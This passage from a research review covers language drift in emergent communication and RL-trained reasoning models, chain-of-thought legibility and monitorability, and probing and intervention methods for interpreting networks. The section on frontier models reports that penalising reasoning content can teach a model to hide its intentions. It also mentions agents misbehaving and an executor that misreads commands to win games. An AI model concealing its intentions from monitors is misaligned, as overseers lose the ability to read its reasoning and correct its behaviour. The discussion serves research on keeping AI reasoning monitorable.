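reward = log p(German | English) + β₁ · log p(English) + β₂ · log p(image | English)

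The second term, the fluency reward, comes from a language model trained on ordinary English and is high when the message is a likely English sentence. The third comes from a network trained to match captions with photographs and is high when the message fits the photograph that the caption describes. The constants β₁ and β₂ weight these two terms.

The fluency reward alone restored much of the English, especially when its language model was trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia. But this reward, log p(English), doesn't depend on the French sentence. Suppose "man" and "child" are equally common in captions and appear in similar phrases. A sender that swaps the two words everywhere writes equally fluent English, and the receiver can learn to swap them back. The image reward would fall, because a message about a man doesn't match a photograph of a child. Lee and colleagues illustrate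 the problem with a sender that has to report two elephants and a lion but writes the fluent, unrelated sentence "democracy is a political system".

The same weakness appears in how often the sender produced a word that appears in the reference translation. Adding the fluency reward raised this share from 57% to 72% for words such as "the" and "a", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. For adjectives, the share fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the image reward as well brought nouns to 43% and adjectives to 33%.

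The image reward alone doesn't produce good English (it scores 14.20), and it can't preserve distinctions that a photograph doesn't show, such as whether the man is somebody's uncle. But together the two rewards brought the English almost back to its starting score and gave better German than the German reward alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms help by narrowing the range of languages the sender has to search.

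### Other ways to keep the language stable

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift in the same translation game without a fluency model or images. They repeated a cycle that starts by copying the current sender, called the student, to make a teacher, and training the teacher for a while on the German captions. The teacher then translates a set of French sentences, and the student learns to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps. They expected the student to pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language more easily than its oddities.

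Joint training without this cycle raised German BLEU by 11.3 points but lowered English BLEU by 10.2. With the cycle, German BLEU rose by 12.6 points and English BLEU stayed at its original level. The cycle limits drift only while it continues, since the English soon deteriorated when Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary joint training partway through.

A more obvious remedy is to keep training the sender on human translations as well. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that this worked for about 150,000 steps and then failed suddenly. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. When the collapse occurred, the gradient of the German loss began to point away from the gradient of the loss on human translations. Combining human translations with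 the teacher–student cycle avoided the collapse.

Designers can also prevent the sender from changing its language at all. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. Its preferred method froze a captioning network and trained only a second component to choose among 20 captions proposed by the frozen network. This worked better with human listeners than the methods that kept adjusting the captioning network. Each caption remains ordinary English, though the choice among captions could still come to carry a private meaning.

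*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies how the meaning of commands can change even when their wording is fixed. In a strategy game, an instructor network chooses one of 500 fixed English commands, and an executor network carries it out. Both networks first learned from human players and were then trained by reinforcement learning, with winning as the only reward. Afterwards, the executor sometimes built a spearman when the command called for a swordman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so misreading the command could help the networks win. A fluency reward could not have prevented this, because every command was already correct English.

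To reduce the drift, the researchers trained one executor with three instructors, each for a version of the game with different rules. They measured drift as the probability that the executor would build a different unit from the one named in a command, summed over the unit types named. The total was 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. The shared executor also won more games in the original version, 76.5% compared with 65.7%.

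A simplified game shows why several tasks can help. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". Let a be the probability that the instructor's message is correct when read as ordinary English, and e the probability that the executor follows the message literally. Training changes a in proportion to e − ½, and e in proportion to a − ½. If a starts at 0.3 and e at 0.6, the executor learns to do the opposite of what it reads, because most of the instructor's messages are wrong. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the starting values of a and e sum to less than 1.

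We can add a second instructor whose task reverses the buttons' roles. If both instructors start with the same habits, their initial effects on the executor cancel, because a message that is wrong for one task is right for the other. Each instructor then adapts to how the executor already reads the messages, which strengthens that reading. The English meaning survives as long as e starts above one half. The proof covers only this very simple game, and there was still considerable drift in the larger game.

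### Reasoning that only the answer rewards

Modern language models often work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. Developers train this ability largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and the reward depends on the result. Valmeekam and colleagues note that developers typically apply no training pressure to the reasoning text. The text is then in the same position as the English in the translation game, except that one network both writes and reads it.

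An early example of drift comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

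*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance, while training on readable examples improved performance over R1-Zero. Mixed languages are weak evidence that the text had lost its meaning, since bilingual people also mix languages and a bilingual reader could follow the text.

Later models produced stranger passages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), Jose found similar passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that removing these passages considerably reduced the models' performance in Jose's tests.

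The passages may well carry information, but a drop in performance after removing them doesn't show that they have a private meaning the model can read. Removing them also shortens the text and leaves the model with a kind of reasoning it hasn't learned to continue from. Either change could reduce performance even if the words meant nothing.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller try to establish when this kind of training leads to drift. They treat a model π as giving a probability to every pair of a reasoning text z and an answer y, for each question x. They compare it with P, the probabilities with which people would write the same pairs, and define language drift as

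LD(π) = average over questions x of KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

KL is the divergence that appeared in the section on probes. Here it is large when the model gives very low probability to something that people often write. They prove three results, on the assumption that there are finitely many possible texts and that each has some probability, however small, of coming from a person:

- Reinforcement learning on final answers sets no upper limit on drift. For any amount of drift, some model has at least that much and earns at least as high a reward as the starting model.
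- Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions, does set a finite limit. The limit depends on the examples and the starting model.
- For any limit on drift, a model that exceeds it can earn a higher reward than every model that respects it.

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without reducing performance on the hardest tasks. The proofs are correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them, because drift, as they define it, doesn't measure whether a text is readable.

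Suppose people explain a solution in two equally clear ways, A and B, each half the time. One model almost always writes A and writes B once in a million times. All of its text is clear English, yet its drift is about 9 bits, and that figure would grow without limit as B became rarer. A second model writes gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise writes like a person. Its drift is only about 6.6 bits, because it still writes each human explanation a hundredth as often as people do.

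The proof of the first theorem builds a model that writes, for every question, the text that people are least likely to write, but the proof works equally well with the text they are most likely to write. A model that always gave the same excellent explanation of each problem would therefore also have unlimited drift. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ P), would be closer to what a reader cares about, since it is large when the model writes things that people almost never write. With that measure, the first theorem would no longer hold under the paper's own assumptions. There are finitely many texts, and people have some probability of writing each one, so the divergence has a finite maximum, although that maximum could be enormous.

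The finite limit in the second theorem is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it exists for almost any set of examples, even one that is mostly nonsense, and it can be very large. Supervised training keeps a model near its examples, so the examples have to be readable.

The third theorem depends on people's mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time and always write readable reasoning. A model could keep all their correct solutions, in the same relative proportions, and almost never give wrong ones. This would raise its reward and leave its reasoning just as readable. Its drift would be 0.5 bits if one in a thousand of its solutions were wrong and 1.5 bits if one in a million were, and it would grow without limit as the model's error rate approached zero.

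Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the model can satisfy the theorem by changing only its answers, not its reasoning, but they argue that this is still language drift. On a task that people usually get wrong, they say, a model that wrote human reasoning followed by correct answers would be using the old words in a new sense. That would be true if the model copied people's wrong reasoning, but it could instead write the correct explanations that people rarely find.

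The translation experiments also show that keeping the intermediate text readable does not always reduce performance. Both the combination of fluency and image rewards and the teacher–student cycle preserved the English while improving the German more than unrestricted training did. DeepSeek's language reward did reduce performance, so the effect has to be determined case by case.

Only the theorems' recoding argument still applies to text. A reward for the final answer doesn't determine what the reasoning must look like. Sullivan and Koller point out that this permits drift without necessarily causing it. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They therefore expect little drift from what they call sharpening, where a model can already solve a task and training only makes its good behaviour more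 frequent. They expect drift when the model has to discover a new way of solving the task.

### Thirty training runs

To test this idea, they trained three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights each, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with written solutions. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on final answers and, separately, by supervised training on the written solutions. They ran each method five times on each model, for 30 runs in total.

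They then tested how legible the resulting solutions were. They cut each solution off at 10% intervals, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each fragment, without the problem, to three other small language models. These models had to predict the original model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. A second test instead used the other runs of the same model with the same training method to make the predictions.

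In the table, the column for accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models often answered a problem and then invented and answered new ones. The last two columns give the area between the two training methods' legibility curves. A negative number means solutions were less legible after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference, other models | Legibility difference, same model's other runs |
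| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterwards. About two thirds of its improvement during reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after the first answer. Its solutions were as legible after reinforcement learning as after supervised training. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their solutions became less legible than those from supervised training. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result, so the difference doesn't just reflect how well each model had learned the task.

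With Llama and Gemma, the solutions were harder to follow even for models from other runs with the same training. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that each run drifted in its own direction. If that also happens in large models, a developer couldn't rely on another model trained the same way to interpret drifted reasoning.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they compare only three models, and Qwen differed from the others not just in the novelty of its task but also in being the largest and by far the most accurate. A stronger test would train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

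The legibility test also has a weakness, because it rewards solutions that reveal the answer early. In one published example, Llama had to work out how many DVDs a seller sold to eight customers. After supervised training it went straight to the number of DVDs, but after reinforcement learning it began by restating the number of customers. A fragment of the second solution is less helpful for guessing the answer, even though each sentence is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related test, in which a weaker model continues a partial solution, and measures length, repetition and changes of approach separately. Separate measures could help distinguish solutions that reveal the answer late from solutions that are unclear.

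The published examples show mild drift. The trained Llama called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog", and it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23. A person can easily follow both solutions. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models never wrote text as illegible as that of some frontier models.

The content of the models' written solutions affected their answers, even where the wording had drifted. Replacing a solution with one of similar length for a different problem lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.6 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen after reinforcement learning.

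### Reasoning text with the wrong content

Text can also help a model when its content has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues trained maze networks to write a record of an A\* search before giving a path. In another experiment, they shuffled the search records in the training data, so each maze kept its own correct path but had a different maze's record. None of the records these networks wrote was valid. The table shows how many mazes each network solved, by the type of maze it had trained on.

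| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 10.0% | not stated |
| Correct records and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Records from other mazes, correct paths | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The networks with irrelevant records did at least as well as those with correct ones. After reinforcement learning, they solved 99.5% of mazes without loops and 98.5% with loops, nine to ten percentage points more than the networks with correct records. Fine-tuning an existing language model with 8 billion weights gave broadly similar results.

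Replacing a small share of the training records with records from other mazes made the networks less accurate, but their accuracy recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the records' consistency matters more than their correctness. One possible explanation is that writing any long text gives the network more steps of computation before it has to output a path. It could then work out the path in its internal activations while the text describes another maze.

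This is a serious problem for anyone who judges reasoning by its form, because the irrelevant records were correctly formatted and looked like real searches. Only a comparison with the maze revealed that they were wrong. But the networks wrote irrelevant records because they were trained on them. The experiment shows that useful text can be meaningless as an account of the solution. It does not show that this is normal in models trained on relevant reasoning, and the test with exchanged solutions suggests that Sullivan and Koller's models did depend on the content of their reasoning.

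Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a network on mazes of limited difficulty and tested it on mazes that required longer searches. Among the mazes it solved, the share with a valid record fell from 88% at search lengths like those in training to 52% at the longest. The length of the networks' records was also a poor guide to difficulty, since it often bore little relation to the number of steps A\* would have needed.

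### Current frontier models

Developers' reports suggest that reading the reasoning of the newest models has become less informative, for several reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published. They distinguish legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from faithfulness, whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Monitorability is broader and includes whether a reader can detect harmful behaviour from the text.

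OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Its written reasoning could therefore be readable English and still omit much of the computation behind its answers. Press reports said that Astra's design lets it do more internal computation before each word, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

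Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still judged its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find some unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. These reports don't establish that language drift is the main cause of the decline in monitorability.

There are also direct signs of drift. When OpenAI published reasoning from a case in which its agents had misbehaved, it added plain-language translations. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would have struggled without them. Such a translation is useful, but it doesn't test whether the text keeps its public meaning, because the translator has to learn how the model uses words.

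One proposal is to score the legibility of reasoning text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores. The score would apply only to tasks that the evaluated model solves, and it would not measure whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. Google DeepMind already reports a measure of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI use other definitions and tests, so the published figures do not yet show whose models have drifted furthest from legible reasoning.

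Rewarding readable text worked in the translation game. But for reasoning models, Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. This risk grows with a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found this ability substantially greater in Astra than in its earlier models, Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

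## What probes cannot establish, and what interventions add

A language model's reasoning text can be readable and still have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Similarly, a probe can find a property in a numerical representation that the rest of the network doesn't use, or miss one that it does use. Researchers can test whether the network uses a property more directly by changing the representation and observing the output, though these interventions can also be misleading.

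### Information the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a task in which knowing the tense could not help. As in the experiments with sentence trees, a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. They then froze the trained encoder and probed it for tense on other sentences, half of them in the present. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

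| Encoder and its starting word vectors | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word vectors, pre-trained | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, pre-trained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Sum of word vectors, random | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Removing tense from the task barely changed the probe's accuracy. Most of the information about tense came from the pre-trained word vectors.

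The experiment shows that the task didn't require tense, but not that the network ignored it. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. Ravichander and colleagues avoid this problem in a second experiment, where the network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so its presence varied during training but never helped with the task. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller representations contained less information about it, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

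### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, erasing it from the representation should make the output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from z. For a yes-or-no property, the probe measures how far z extends in some direction w, where w has length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every representation: z′ = z − (w · z) w.
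3. Train a new probe on the result and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the erased representation to the original head and measure its accuracy.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which the head uses to predict words. Because any change to a representation can make predictions worse, they also erased an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before erasure, the head was right about 94% of the time.

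| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
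| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but erasing that information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than erasing random directions did.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to the damage, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude. This is weak evidence because raw accuracy depends heavily on how common the most common label is. If we subtract that baseline first, the rank correlation becomes 0.77. But the six properties rank in exactly the same order by number of erased directions as by damage, so with only six properties, neither correlation can establish whether probe accuracy is related to the damage. The result for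 phrase boundaries doesn't depend on either correlation.

Even that result depends on BERT being able to see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. A network may therefore use a property for some inputs and not for others.

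Probes sometimes find information that a network uses. Belinkov describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's internal states in the direction that improved the predictions of a probe for singular and plural. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

### A board position that linear probes missed

A probe can also fail to find information that is present. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of Othello moves, for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, which suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

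Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of by colour. This raised linear accuracy from about 75% to over 99%, as mentioned earlier. Colour information was also present, since a probe with a hidden layer identified the colours 98.7% of the time.

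Linear probes missed them because colour depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and let t be 1 on odd-numbered moves, when black plays, and 0 on even ones. A disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes a·m + b·t + k and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and k > 0, which add up to a + b + 2k > 0. The two white cases require a + k < 0 and b + k < 0, which add up to a + b + 2k < 0. These sums contradict each other, so no linear probe on m and t can recover the colour, even though m and t together determine it.

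A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. The probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training examples to converge, so a much smaller dataset could have produced a misleadingly low score. A more basic limitation, which Belinkov notes, is that researchers have to choose a property before they can probe for it. In a designed network, the designer has already chosen the property, but training may have replaced it with a closely related one, such as "mine" instead of "black".

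Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board. In each of 1,000 positions, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's internal state at every layer to switch the owner of one disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's moves therefore changed as they should if the directions have their proposed meanings.

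However, the board explains only part of how the network predicts moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at a layer before the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Changing the network's internal board still changed its moves in those positions, so it probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

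*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

### Reading a correlated property

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. Braun discusses a probe that Liu and colleagues trained on a language model's activations to detect whether the model had seen a text during training. It reached an AUC of 0.70 on a benchmark in which the texts the model had seen were older than the ones it hadn't. Das and colleagues found that a classifier can separate such sets by topic and style alone, without using the model. When the seen and unseen texts came from the same dataset, the probe's AUCs were only 0.54 and 0.52, where chance is 0.50. Some of the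 drop may be because the models in this second test had seen each text only once or twice.

Braun therefore requires that someone who reads only the texts be unable to tell the two sets apart. For the find module, an equivalent test set would show cats on grass and on leads as often as dogs. Braun also reads the model's state before the model sees the correct answer to a test question. A probe that reads the state afterwards could be detecting how easy the question is for the model instead of whether the model has seen the question before.

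With these and other controls, Braun found no sign of the test material in any model, including some whose developers had deliberately trained them on it. Strict controls remove false discoveries, but they can make a weak real signal hard to detect.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Correlations between properties are a particular problem for erasure because erasure removes whatever direction the probe found. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a correlated property even when the intended one is perfectly readable and would be enough on its own.

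In an invented example, an encoder describes each animal by two numbers. The first, z1, is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and the second, z2, is positive for black animals and negative for white ones. The head classifies the animal as a dog or a cat from the sign of z1 and never uses z2. Most of the dogs are black and most of the cats are white.

| Animal | Share | Representation (z1, z2) | After erasing "black" | Head's answer after erasure |
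| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black dog | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| White cat | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Black cat | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | cat |
| White dog | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | dog |

A probe for "black" could use z2 alone and always be right. But standard training methods tend to find the dividing line with the widest gap to the nearest examples. The nearest animals are at a distance of 1 from the line if the probe uses z2 alone, and √2 (about 1.41) if it uses the sum z1 + z2, which is also always right. The probe's direction is then w = (1, 1)/√2.

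Erasing this direction moves black dogs and white cats to the same point. The head used to classify every animal correctly, but it now performs at chance on these two groups, which make up 80% of the animals, so its accuracy falls to 60%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the head relied on colour. Some colour information also survives the erasure, because black cats and white dogs still have different representations. A second round of erasure would remove the only remaining direction.

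The controls used by Elazar and colleagues could miss this error. One control erases random directions, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions these rarely coincide with the one the head uses, so erasing a few of them does little damage. Their other control gives the true property back to the network and retrains its last part. If accuracy recovers, they infer that the erasure removed little else. In this example, accuracy would return to 100% because all the undecided black animals are dogs and all the undecided white ones are cats.

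Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real classifiers. They trained one to judge whether a sentence contradicted another without using negation words such as "never", so erasing negation should have left it unchanged. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. In a synthetic task, stopping the erasure when accuracy had just begun to drop left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted property than it had been at the start. Another method, which trains the encoder so that a probe fails, also made a classifier rely on a property it hadn't used before. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property.

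Elazar and colleagues had already warned that a probe may pick up features that merely correlate with a property, and that their method removes only what a linear probe can find. Removing too much makes a property look more important than it is. That could explain part of the damage from erasing parts of speech, but not why erasing phrase boundaries did no harm.

### Replacing a value with one from another input

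Erasure predicts only that the output will get worse. If researchers change a property's value instead, the intended meaning predicts a particular new output, which is a stricter test. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) makes this distinction between removing information and modifying it. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from the network's own representation of another input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate the method with addition:

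1. State what the part should mean. Here it should indicate whether to carry a one, which is necessary when the last digits add up to more than 9.
2. Choose a base input, such as 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and a source input, such as 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't.
3. Run the network on both and record the representations.
4. Run the base input again, but replace the part in question with its value from the source.
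5. Compare the output with the prediction. Without the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs with the predicted output. Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model works in much the same way, except that a person supplies the new value.

The two-bit example shows what this method can detect. The encoder turns the bits c1 and c2 into z1 and z2, which the head adds. To test whether z1 means c1, we run the network on one input (the base) but replace z1 with its value from another input (the source). If the base is 01 and the source is 10, the replacement should have the same effect as changing c1 from 0 to 1, so the sum should change from 1 to 2. The last column covers all 16 pairs of base and source.

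| Encoder | (z1, z2) after replacing z1 | Output (should be 2) | Correct over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended: (c1, c2) | (1, 1) | 2 | 100% |
| Swapped: (c2, c1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 37.5% |
| Shifted: (c1 + 1, c2 − 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 100% |
| Collapsed: (c1 + c2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |

The shifted encoder passes the interchange test, although the designer's threshold gives the correct c1 only half the time. The replacement value comes from the same encoder, so it is already in the format the head uses. Interchange therefore tests whether the head uses z1 as c1, but not whether a person could read c1 from z1 by the original rule.

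The swapped encoder would score 100% if we replaced z2 instead. No replacement can work perfectly for the collapsed encoder, because 01 and 10 have the same representation. Setting c1 to 1 should give 2 for 01 and 1 for 10, but the head receives the same input for both.

### How much freedom to allow the search

Researchers usually don't know where a network encodes a property, so they use an invertible map φ to re-express the representation in new coordinates, replace one or more of them, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They train φ to make the network's outputs match the predictions as often as possible. In most studies, φ can only rotate the representation.

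*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction the method can match almost any network to any algorithm. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, that different inputs always have different representations, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. It also requires the network to have enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps. A flexible enough map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs and selects a state with the desired output, in which case the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

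This also happened in practice with networks that couldn't do the task. In one test, the model reads a story in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the two names appear. With a large non-linear map, language models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%.

The theorem concerns whether a map exists, not whether it works on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the trained maps had low accuracy on names absent from the maps' training data. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, approaching perfect accuracy only as the model learned the task. These findings suggest testing maps on unfamiliar inputs and restricting the kind of map used. But restricting φ to rotations assumes that the network encodes the property linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins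 Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet found a counterexample to this assumption in a large pre-trained language model, although small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use non-linear codes.

Linear maps can mislead as well. Suppose a language model represents the subject of a sentence by two numbers, n and g. The verb is "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The value of g is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. "The man" is then (−1, −2) and "the woman" is (−1, 2). Replacing the man's position along the direction (1, 1) with the woman's adds 2 to both numbers and gives (1, 0), so the verb changes from "is" to "are". Gender therefore appears to control whether the verb is plural, even though g has no effect on the verb.

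Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found the parasite feature for gender and verbs in the language model Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that linear maps of this kind exist whenever both directions exist and separate the cases clearly enough.

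The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because researchers had considered it a plausible part of how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers. Using the same kind of map, the researchers found two dimensions through which they could apparently control the carry. But erasing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the digits are random, 45% of additions need a carry from the last digits, so losing the carry should have reduced accuracy far more. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

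A further proposed check is to move the representation to many points in the two dimensions and record the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### Unnatural activations

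An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. In the examples above, no animal had the representation (0, 0) before erasure, and neither "the man" nor "the woman" had (1, 0). The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed by activating a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs, and called the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an explanation isn't wrong just because it involves them. Grant and colleagues call departures from normal activations harmless if later layers ignore them and harmful if they trigger hidden pathways. Parasite features show that an intervention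 can mislead even when the activations look natural, since the network may often reach the changed state from other inputs.

Designed networks avoid much of this difficulty because the designer has already chosen which part should represent the concept, so a researcher can replace exactly that part without training a map. Some freedom in the matching is still reasonable if training has recoded the representation. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study concepts that each occupy a block of several numbers. They prove that any reversible recoding inside the blocks preserves the effects of interventions on whole blocks. The blocks may also change position, as long as the researcher tracks which one belongs to which concept.

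If a recoding mixes blocks, setting one variable may no longer correspond to setting one block to a fixed value. Suppose two units hold the bits x1 and x2, and a recoding replaces the first with their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ. Setting x1 to 0 then requires copying the second unit into the first, and no fixed value of a single unit has the same effect. A probe with access to both units could still recover x1 perfectly.

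### What each kind of test supports

The table sets out what a researcher can conclude from four tests of an intermediate representation.

| Test | A good result supports | Other explanations for a poor result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained probe | The property, or something correlated with it, is decodable | The probe is too weak, has too little data or uses the wrong labels |
| Fixed readout, such as a probe trained before end-to-end training | The information is still where the readout expects it | Training has moved or recoded the information |
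| Designer's rule compared with annotations | The output has its intended meaning on inputs like those tested | The network makes ordinary mistakes, or the annotators drew the boundaries differently |
| Intervention | The head responds to this part as the intended meaning predicts | The researcher changed the wrong part, or created an unnatural state |

The natural first step is to compare the find module's output with annotated boxes, then use a retrained probe if the score is low. To learn whether the filter and count modules rely on that output, a researcher can then replace a box's number with one from another picture and check whether the count changes as it should, preferably using pictures where colour and species are uncorrelated.

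The results apply to the trained network and the data used in the test. Belinkov points out that researchers can't generalise these results to every network with the same architecture. A find module that passes all four tests may fail after another training run, so the designer has to test each new version.
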